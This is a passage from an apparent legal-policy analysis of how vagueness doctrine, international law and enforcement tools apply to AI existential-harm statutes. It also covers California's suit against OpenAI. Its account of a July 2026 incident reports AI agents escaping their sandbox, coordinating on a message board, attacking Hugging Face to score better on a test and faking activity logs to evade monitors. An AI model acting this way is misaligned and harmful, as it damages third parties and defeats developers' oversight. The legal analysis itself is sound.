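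Finally, the judge had to decide whether the imagined danger was "serious". The only guide was the list of four crimes, which are not equally dangerous. Justice Antonin Scalia compared it to a list of shades of red that includes navy blue.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), six justices held the residual clause unconstitutionally vague. They thought judges had to guess both the size of a risk and how much risk was enough, and that either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but not both together. The Court's earlier decisions supported this view. It had decided four cases on the clause since 2007 and had used a different test in each of the three that turned on the level of risk. Two other justices agreed that Johnson should win but not that the clause was vague, and Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

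The government argued that the clause was valid because some crimes are obviously dangerous. Scalia answered that in 1921 the Court had struck down a law forbidding grocers to charge an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unjust. A government defending an AI statute therefore cannot save a vague definition by pointing to an obvious case, such as an AI system that has already taken over the world. The government also warned that dozens of other laws refer to a "substantial risk". The justices did not doubt those laws in general, because they apply the phrase to what a real person did on a particular occasion.

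Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to deportation. FindLaw explains that James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions, faced removal under a clause covering any felony that by its nature involves a "substantial risk" of physical force. The justices held this clause void as well, by five votes to four. Chemerinsky's *What Sessions v. Dimaya means for immigration law* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's conclusion that it had the same two faults as the clause in *Johnson*. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Sessions v. Dimaya* that California's crime of burglary covered both armed intruders and door-to-door salesmen with shady products, so nobody could say what an ordinary burglary was.

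The government asked for a less strict test because deportation is not a criminal punishment, but four justices refused, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Crime-based removal provision is unconstitutionally vague*. Drafters should therefore not count on a civil label to protect a law with very heavy penalties, such as one that lets a regulator close a company.

### "Could lead to" and "greatly accelerate"

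The American superintelligence bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and bans systems that display any of them. The phrase "could lead to" is harmless if it only explains why Congress chose the six traits, because a prosecutor would not have to prove it. It would invite a vagueness challenge if it were itself the test, for example in a clause that banned any other trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The judge would have to imagine how an existing system might develop into one that nobody has ever seen, with no minimum probability to apply. That is very close to the task that courts could not manage in *Johnson*. "Could" is also looser than "serious potential risk", since even faster chips or mathematical education could lead to superintelligence.

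A court might try to save such a clause by reading it to cover only systems about to become superintelligent, much as the Supreme Court narrowed "tends to disturb" in *Grayned*. But AI researchers disagree about which systems are close to superintelligence, whereas teachers can tell when noise is about to stop a lesson.

The first of the bill's six traits, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, is easier to defend. Nobody has to imagine an ordinary AI system, because the one in the dock is available for testing. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to finish a set of research projects without AI, five weeks with last year's model and four weeks with the new one. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

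- compared with no AI, 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5
- compared with last year's model, 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25

Courts routinely decide questions of degree, such as whether 2.5 times as fast counts as "greatly", and *Johnson* allows them to when they are judging actual conduct. A more serious problem is that the reported wording does not specify the baseline for comparison. A prosecutor who can choose between a baseline that gives 2.5 times and one that gives 1.25 times can choose whom to charge, much like the discretion the police had in *Kolender*. Congress could fix this by naming the baseline.

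The bill's cognitive definition, a system that exceeds human ability, is more like the clause in *Johnson*, because a judge would have to imagine a typical human and typical tasks before measuring anything. Testing the AI system does not help, because the uncertainty is about what to compare it with.

Some lawyers think the statute's wording was not the main problem in *Johnson*. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) asked whether the problem was instead the "categorical" approach, which made judges ignore what the defendant had done. If so, most AI statutes are fairly safe from a vagueness challenge, since they concern a particular system or a particular company's conduct.

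A definition based on test results can be precise for abilities that testers can measure, such as hacking. But nobody can safely test the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so judges would have to imagine how events might unfold, and two judges might imagine them differently. Testing also comes late, because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas someone convicted of possessing an illegal gun could have looked at the gun first. A law against creating the model would punish people who had no way of knowing what it could do. The law would give fairer notice if it instead banned keeping or releasing the model after tests had shown what it could do.

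### Vagueness claims against AI laws

Courts have already heard vagueness challenges to AI statutes, though those statutes addressed much smaller harms. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish "a high-level summary" of their training data, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets without compensation. xAI also argued that the law was too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

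On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops models. Such arguments are especially weak in a vagueness challenge to a business regulation, because under *Hoffman Estates* the court looks first at the complainant's own conduct.

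The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it would probably win, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief on 22 July defending transparency laws (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The phrase "high-level summary" is loose by itself, but the statute lists twelve things that the summary must cover, which should help California.

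xAI's complaint against Colorado's law on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems called the law "unconstitutionally vague" and an invitation to arbitrary enforcement because it left key terms undefined, according to The Colorado Sun. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* identifies "historical discrimination" as one of the disputed terms. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, but it argued equal protection rather than vagueness, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By May a federal court had paused enforcement, and AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a bill to remove the duties to audit for bias and make disclosures, and to delay the law until January 2027. xAI may therefore get much of what it wanted without a ruling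 on whether the terms were vague.

In a third suit, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI attacked the ban only as a restriction on speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and xAI appealed. Despite the severe penalty, xAI may have left out a vagueness claim because anyone can recognise the banned feature.

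None of these laws is criminal, so the judges had no reason to apply the strictest form of the vagueness test. Courts would apply that form if a company were criminally charged under a statute on existential harm, and the company could base its challenge on a real accusation instead of hypotheticals.

### Legality outside the United States

International courts apply a similar idea, the legality principle, but vague drafting has different consequences there. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids the ICC to convict anyone of conduct that was not a crime within its jurisdiction at the time. The article also requires crimes to be strictly construed, forbids extending them by analogy, and requires any ambiguity to be interpreted in favour of the accused. An American judge can strike down a vague criminal law, whereas an ICC judge would usually keep the crime and give it the narrowest reasonable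 meaning. A vague definition might therefore remain in force but cover almost nobody.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most of Europe, also requires that people be able to foresee that their conduct is criminal. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager who had sold products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacies argued that the legal definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, holding that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, particularly if they run a business and are used to being careful.

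This standard suits AI developers, who employ lawyers and have time to consult them before a training run that lasts months. But a lawyer who can explain what "material improvement" means in the British superintelligence draft still cannot tell a client whether a model that does not yet exist will improve. The draft's list of authorities that a system must be able to defeat would be easier to advise on, since it is clear who the army and the police are.

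If British judges found that such an Act breached Article 7, they could only declare it incompatible with the Convention, and it would stay in force until Parliament changed it.

### Is ecocide too vague?

Scholars have already debated vagueness in the definition of ecocide, which shares many of its problems with existential harm. ICC Forum's *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work* argues that the expert panel's definition rests on four words without objective limits: wanton, severe, widespread and long-term. Its test case is Nam Theun 2, a hydroelectric dam in Laos. When it was built, the dam provided 42% of the country's generating capacity. It also displaced more than 6,000 people, flooded forests and reduced the rivers' biodiversity.

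The builders were "wanton" if the damage was clearly excessive compared with the benefits, but a minister who wants electricity and a displaced villager would weigh these differently. A river valley might count as a limited area in a large country and as a widespread one on a small island. Damage is "long-term" if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable period, but fish may return years before a forest does. According to the article, very little in nature is strictly irreversible, since ecosystems can recover over centuries. A judge who took the word literally would almost never find ecocide, and a looser reading would again require deciding what period is reasonable. "Irreversible" loss of human control raises the same difficulty, because a revolution could always restore that control in 500 years.

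The article warns that a flexible definition of ecocide could lead to arbitrary enforcement as well as inadequate notice. Most of the ICC's defendants have come from Africa, and countries that are still building dams, mines and power grids could attract more prosecutions than rich countries that finished theirs long ago. The article adds that Armenia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Georgia all have loosely worded ecocide laws, and that there seem to be no reported convictions under any national ecocide offence. The wording may be part of the reason, but governments also rarely prosecute industries they own or depend on.

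The best reply is that crimes against humanity began with terms that were just as open. The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 listed murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and "other inhumane acts" against civilians, without explaining what made an act inhumane. Judges filled in the meaning over the following decades. In 2008, appeals judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that forced marriage was an inhumane act, although no treaty had listed it. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted this kind of development. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), it held that a man's conviction for raping his wife did not violate Article 7, although English law had traditionally said that husbands could not commit that crime. The judges reasoned that courts may clarify a crime gradually if the result is consistent with its essence and reasonably foreseeable.

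The reply works only for conduct that everyone already knows is wrong. Killean notes that international courts have been flexible about legality for universally abhorrent acts like forced marriage, but that this is harder for environmental damage, where clear prohibitions are lacking. No Nuremberg defendant could claim not to know that murder was a crime, but someone who builds a dam with a government permit could sincerely believe it is legal. Similarly, a person who releases a virus to kill everyone has no real complaint about the wording of a crime of omnicide. But a developer who trains a large model is doing something that governments subsidise, and deserves a clearer warning of when it becomes a crime.

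### What clearer drafting costs

The simplest way to avoid vagueness is to set a numerical limit on something people can measure. Nobody can call a speed limit of 70 vague, and a company can check whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations before it starts. A ban on any model with more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction would not avoid vagueness, because experts would disagree about the estimate as much as they do about a "substantial risk".

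Legislators can also list the routes to disaster, as SB 53 does with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A closed list gives excellent notice, but it omits any route the drafters failed to think of. The ecocide panel rejected a list partly because polluters would infer that anything missing from it was allowed, and that inference would be correct under a rule of strict construction.

Killean suggests a compromise for ecocide that combines a general definition, a list of examples and a residual category for new kinds of harm. This keeps the law flexible, but the clause struck down in *Johnson* also consisted of examples followed by general words. The Rome Statute handles this better because its modern version of "other inhumane acts" names the feature that the examples share. It covers only acts similar to those listed that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. A statute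 on existential harm could likewise list engineered pathogens and attacks on the world's food supply, then add other acts capable of killing most of humanity.

A mental element also makes a law fairer, because it protects people who did not realise what they were doing. The justices relied on one in both *Grayned* and *Hoffman Estates*. However, it gives prosecutors more to prove, and careless people may escape liability. It also does not define an undefined word. An engineer may know that a model makes research 2.5 times as fast and still not know whether the law considers that "greatly". The requirement works best when it refers to a plain fact, such as having received a particular test result.

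Regulations can supply details that a legislature cannot foresee or keep up to date. In *Hoffman Estates* the Supreme Court remarked that they will often be enough to clarify an uncertain economic law. American officials can also write rules that carry criminal penalties. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Court upheld charges against shepherds who had grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit required by the agriculture secretary's rules. The drawback is that an unelected official, or a minister whom the industry has persuaded, decides much of what the crime is. The next minister can reverse the decision, and until somebody writes the rules, companies have only the vague statute to go by.

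Safe harbours take the opposite approach and describe conduct that is always legal. A statute could provide that developers commit no offence if they run the regulator's published tests, report the results truthfully and score below a set limit. Companies like this because they can plan around it. But they may aim to pass the tests instead of making their models safe, and if the tests miss something, the law protects whoever released the dangerous model. A drafter can reduce this risk by making the protection expire after six months and denying it to anyone who knew that the tests had missed a problem.

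Companies that are still unsure whether the law covers them can ask for an official interpretation in advance. The village of Hoffman Estates had such a procedure, which the shop did not use before it sued. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, and the department must give an opinion within 30 days. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal, which prosecutors can try to rebut. A similar procedure for large training runs would need officials who understand the technology well enough to answer, and companies would have to trust them with commercial secrets. A favourable ruling could also be wrong, so it should lapse when new test results contradict it.

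How precise the definition should be depends on the penalty. For a duty to publish a safety plan, a phrase like "material risk" is precise enough, and its flexibility is useful. For an offence that carries years in prison, the law should describe at least the conduct clearly enough for an engineer to recognise it. For instance, Congress could replace a ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" research with a ban on releasing any system that lets a team finish a published set of projects in less than half the time it needs with the tools on sale on a stated date. It could then limit the crime to people who had seen the test result. That version would probably survive a vagueness challenge, but it would also give companies a reason to make their models do badly on those projects. The regulator would therefore have to keep some of the projects secret, and developers could not check their models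 against those.

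## Enforcing the definition before the harm occurs

A company that trains its model to do badly on a regulator's tests expects to gain more than it risks. Legislators use penalties to change that calculation, and in the simplest economic account a penalty deters by its expected size:

expected penalty = probability of paying × amount

If dumping a lorry-load of chemicals saves a factory $10,000 but carries a one in ten chance of a $200,000 fine, the expected penalty is $20,000, so dumping does not pay. The expected penalty for causing extinction is zero, however large the fine, because no court would be left to impose it. Prison has the same problem, since anyone who caused extinction would also be dead. The threat of prison would also do little to deter an executive who already accepts the risk of extinction for their own family.

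Even if some courts still work after a disaster, the threat of damages deters too little, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cut the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity from 1% to 0.1%. At $10 million a life, 830 million deaths are a loss of $8.3 quadrillion, so the precaution is worth about $75 trillion to everybody else. To a company that fears only bankruptcy, it is worth 0.9% of $1 trillion, or $9 billion. If the disaster happened, the company's entire value would provide about $1,200 for each person killed.

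### Attempt, conspiracy and incitement

Under the Genocide Convention, a person can be guilty of attempted genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, or "direct and public incitement" to commit it before anyone has died.

In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted one of the station's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, and in 2007 the appeals judges confirmed that incitement is a crime even if no listener obeys. They also held that broadcasts spreading hatred without directly calling for killing did not count as incitement. Conspiracy to commit genocide is complete as soon as two people agree to it. The Rome Statute leaves out conspiracy, partly because many legal systems do not punish agreement alone. An attempt requires someone to begin carrying out the crime by what the Statute calls a "substantial step", and a person who freely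 gives up the plan is not liable for the attempt.

If omnicide were a crime, these rules would work well against a cult that wants to end human life. Its members would be guilty of conspiracy once they agreed to release a virus and of attempt once they started to make it. A leader who told a crowd to join in would be guilty of incitement.

Laws against conspiracy, incitement and attempt work less well against one person with an AI model. Someone who spends a month planning a plague with a chatbot has not conspired with anyone, since the law does not treat a model as a person. Incitement does not apply either, because typing instructions to a model is not public. An attempt requires a substantial step, and by then the virus may be nearly ready. One possible remedy is an offence like the one in Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which makes any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act a crime,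 with a maximum sentence of life, if the person intends to commit the act or help someone else commit it. Under an equivalent rule for omnicide, the month of planning would be enough, though the prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

None of these offences covers a developer who hopes nothing will go wrong, because each requires the same specific intent as the completed crime.

### The duty of states to prevent genocide

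Governments have a duty to prevent genocide even if they do not intend it themselves. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a "serious risk" that genocide will happen. It must use all the means reasonably available to it, though it does not have to succeed, and a state with more influence over the likely killers must do more. The court found that Serbia had broken this duty at Srebrenica because it had armed and paid the Bosnian Serb forces, must have known the danger, and did nothing to prevent the killings.

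Under the ruling, a state cannot excuse itself by showing that its efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. A government therefore could not refuse to restrain its own AI companies on the ground that foreign rivals would carry on anyway.

But the judges also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. A state that ignores a serious risk therefore commits no breach if no genocide follows. If a treaty on existential harm copied this rule, a state could not be in breach until the harm had occurred, when nobody could bring a claim. The treaty would have to make the failure to act a breach in itself.

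The ICJ can act sooner by ordering provisional measures, which bind a state while its case continues. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, almost seven years before it decided that Myanmar had committed genocide. China and the United States, which have the largest AI industries, have largely protected themselves from such orders. China does not accept the clause of the Genocide Convention that gives the ICJ jurisdiction, and the United States accepts it only for cases it specifically agrees to.

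### Whom the ICC can try

At the 1998 negotiations in Rome, France proposed that the International Criminal Court (ICC) should try companies as well as people, but dropped the idea because too many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law. An international court can in principle try a company. In 2016 the UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. But countries have not agreed to give the ICC this power. Even if its Statute included an extinction crime, its judges could not try an AI company or order one to stop a training run.

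The ICC also requires that the crime occur on a member state's territory or that the suspect be a member state's national, unless the UN Security Council refers the case or a state consents to it. The United States and China have never joined, but that would not fully protect their engineers. In 2019 ICC judges allowed an investigation into the deportation of the Rohingya from Myanmar, which is not a member, because the victims had ended up in Bangladesh, which is. By the same reasoning, if a system trained in San Francisco killed people in France, the court might have jurisdiction over the Americans who trained it.

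Adding a new crime would create a stranger gap, because the amendment rule that lets a member state shield its nationals by not ratifying does not mention the nationals of states outside the treaty. If France accepted a crime of endangering humanity and Britain did not, a British engineer could not be tried for deaths in Paris, while an American in theory could. States closed this gap for the crime of aggression by exempting non-members altogether, and the United States would surely demand the same for a new crime.

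### Crimes of creating a danger

National law offers more models for enforcement before harm occurs. German traffic law, for example, has two offences of drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to drive safely commits the lesser offence even on an empty road, and the more serious one if they actually put someone's life at risk, for example by forcing a cyclist into a ditch. Lawyers call the first abstract endangerment and the second concrete endangerment.

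A concrete offence would be almost impossible to use against extinction, because the prosecutor would have to show that a particular system came close to killing everyone. An abstract offence avoids that problem, but the legislature must identify a type of conduct that is dangerous enough to ban in every case. For AI, that type has to be narrow. Training a large model is too broad, but a company could recognise and avoid testing a model's hacking ability on a network that no independent engineer has inspected.

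British safety law lies between the two, and it applies to companies. Since 1974 employers have had to run their businesses, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to health or safety risks. In 1989 inspectors found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in the cooling system of London's Science Museum. The museum argued that nobody had proved the bacteria reached the street. The Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction in 1993, holding that a risk means a possibility of danger and that the prosecutor did not have to prove anyone had inhaled the bacteria. Once the prosecutor shows a risk, the employer has to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

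This is the best existing model for an endangerment offence against AI companies, and its limits are also useful to a drafter. The penalty for a company is a fine, which makes the reversed burden of proof tolerable. The offence protects health and safety, so it excludes risks to other people's computers unless somebody could be hurt.

### Possession bans and licences

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Britain put those words into a criminal statute in 1974, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A laboratory that makes vaccines may keep a little anthrax, but a man with ten kilograms of it in his garage has no peaceful justification for that quantity. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that he planned to use it.

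The test works because type and quantity reveal purpose. They reveal much less about an AI model, because the same model that helps a bank find flaws in its own systems can break into somebody else's, and a single copy can become thousands in a day. Nuclear rules can also rely on quantity, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb and can weigh it. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. A ban on possessing a dangerous model would resemble the biological treaty more than the nuclear rules, because model weights have no mass, smell or radiation for inspectors to detect.

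Licensing gives prosecutors less to prove. They can convict someone of running a reactor without a licence without arguing about what the reactor might have done. For AI, the offence would be to train or release a model above a stated level without a permit, and the officials who issue permits would make the difficult judgments about danger. They could do this before anything went wrong, attach conditions and withdraw permission quickly, but they could also judge wrongly. American regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and grounded it only in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. AI regulators would also be tempted to rely on company employees, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the models.

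### Court orders

A judge can order someone to stop before any harm occurs. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii for an order halting the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In 2010 the appeals court agreed and added that Wagner's speculative fear of future harm gave him no standing to sue.

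Physicists had good grounds for thinking the collider safe, so the outcome was right. But the rule would also stop a plaintiff with a better case. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about the effect of naval sonar on whales, the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking an early injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 10% chance of extinction is not likely in the ordinary sense. A legislature that wants judges to act on such a risk has to say so, or let a public official obtain an order by proving a breach of a specific rule, such as a missed test.

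### The July 2026 attack

OpenAI's July incident is the first large test of how these tools apply to AI. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. OpenAI believed it had isolated the models from the internet. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could leave one another notes, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to do better on their test.

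The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No one was hurt. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out itself, and OpenAI connected them with its own test only days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

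No law of attempt or conspiracy applies, because no human wanted the attack. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is not much better suited. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group whose *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* deals mainly with Europe, sees an arguable case under the Act, but courts would have to settle hard questions about intent and the responsibility of companies. The institute wants Congress to amend the Act to cover developers who recklessly cause break-ins through their agents. On the published facts, the decision of 27 June is the kind of evidence a prosecutor would use under such an amendment.

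### Was it an incident in law?

If nobody committed a crime, a duty to report the attack might at least have alerted officials. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report a "serious incident" without undue delay. Each term covers four kinds of incident. The table compares the attack with all eight, using the text of SB 53 in AGORA and the Institute for Law & AI's analysis of the EU Act.

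| Law | What counts as an incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft, alteration or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No, nobody was injured |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No, control was lost but nobody was injured |
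| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| EU | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law |
| EU | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | No sign of a serious enough breach |
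| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | No, if property means physical objects |

The cyberattack had most of the features that Californian legislators worried about and lacked only the scale. Models that had evaded their developer's control carried it out without human supervision, and any damage to data would qualify as property damage because SB 53 counts intangible property.

Only the provision on deception might have applied, since some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. It exempts behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED treats this exemption as covering OpenAI's test, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to deceive their monitors. It is harder to tell whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI thinks a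 developer cannot make that judgment with confidence. A company that is unsure whether it must report an embarrassing event has an incentive to decide that it need not.

The state took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because that bill's final version counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, as an incident even if no harm followed. But the bill still required the event to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar doubt.

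In Europe, the dispute is about the word "property" in the definition of a serious incident. The EU's drafters wrote that definition for AI products such as medical software and later applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, "property" in the product setting appears to mean physical objects, and the attack broke none. On this reading, an AI system could erase the records of every company in Europe without doing serious harm to property.

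The European Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed does the same, but neither binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason.

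A second doubt is whether these laws cover unreleased models. The EU Act applies to models on the European market, but an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it had gone on sale on 9 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute argues that its involvement brings the whole incident within the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much less certain. It is also unclear whether California's SB 53 covers the internal model, because the public does not know whether its training exceeded the law's compute threshold.

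Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company now wanted a tougher version of a law it had opposed. An executive order has since told state officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a list of events that a developer would have to report whether or not harm results:

- somebody gains access to, alters or copies unreleased model weights without permission
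- a model gets round its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption

An engineer can tell whether any of these has happened without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. The institute would add near misses, apply the duty to the developer's other general-purpose models whatever their size, and let the state compel records and testimony. It would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise companies that monitored less closely would have fewer incidents to report. The main drawback is the number of reports. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and an office that received such reports from every developer would need staff who could tell the serious ones from the rest.

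### California sues

Because SB 53 had not required a report, California turned to older law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river.

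Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", so the state is putting something close to existential harm before a judge, but only as background. To win, Bonta has to prove only bad business practices and a continuing danger to other people's computers.

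The suit does not bring a claim under SB 53. Its caption does not cite the Act, and the state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is the penalty for unfair competition, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The state could still use the Act indirectly by arguing that OpenAI broke SB 53 and thereby competed unfairly, because California courts treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice.

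Bonta could conceivably have brought a claim directly under SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about them, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its internal policies. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Bonta most likely chose the Unfair Competition Law because a violation is easier to prove. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, while the Unfair Competition Law usually requires only that the public was likely to be deceived.

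The size of the penalty depends on how the judge counts. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each of two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a Californian appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, because the company had sent out misleading material in very large numbers.

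The court orders matter more because the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, and a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to remove it. Bonta could therefore obtain rules on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests without proving that any test might kill people. Xinhua reports that the state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

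Nuisance is an uncertain legal tool. In 2017 a Californian court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and made them pay towards removing it. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate products. OpenAI can say that it has already tightened its safeguards, and its spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's best answer on safeguards is that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to his investigators after disclosing only 27 to the public. The complaint about being singled out is a fair criticism of lawsuits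 in general, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, whose systems have also broken into other organizations.

### How large the penalties are

| Law or proposal | Heaviest penalty | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | No |
| California's suit against OpenAI | $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus lost profits | No |
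| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Full damages, plus $5 million for each violation, with no limit for critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for organizations | No |
| ControlAI's British draft | Life imprisonment | No |

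SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies that face it. Large frontier developers have revenues above $500 million a year, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to the large ones, so a smaller company can hide an incident without being penalized. Low fines can still be enough for a duty as easy as sending a report, provided that somebody finds out when a company fails to send one. Only the Attorney General can sue, and before July he had little chance of learning of a violation.

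The two superintelligence bills are at the other extreme. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but federal law is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly helping to develop an atomic weapon. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving a company, and would have a federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. The threat of dissolution is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because investors would lose everything and so have a reason to ask questions early. But it is hard to carry out against a company whose models run hospitals and banks, and directors who know this may not believe the threat.

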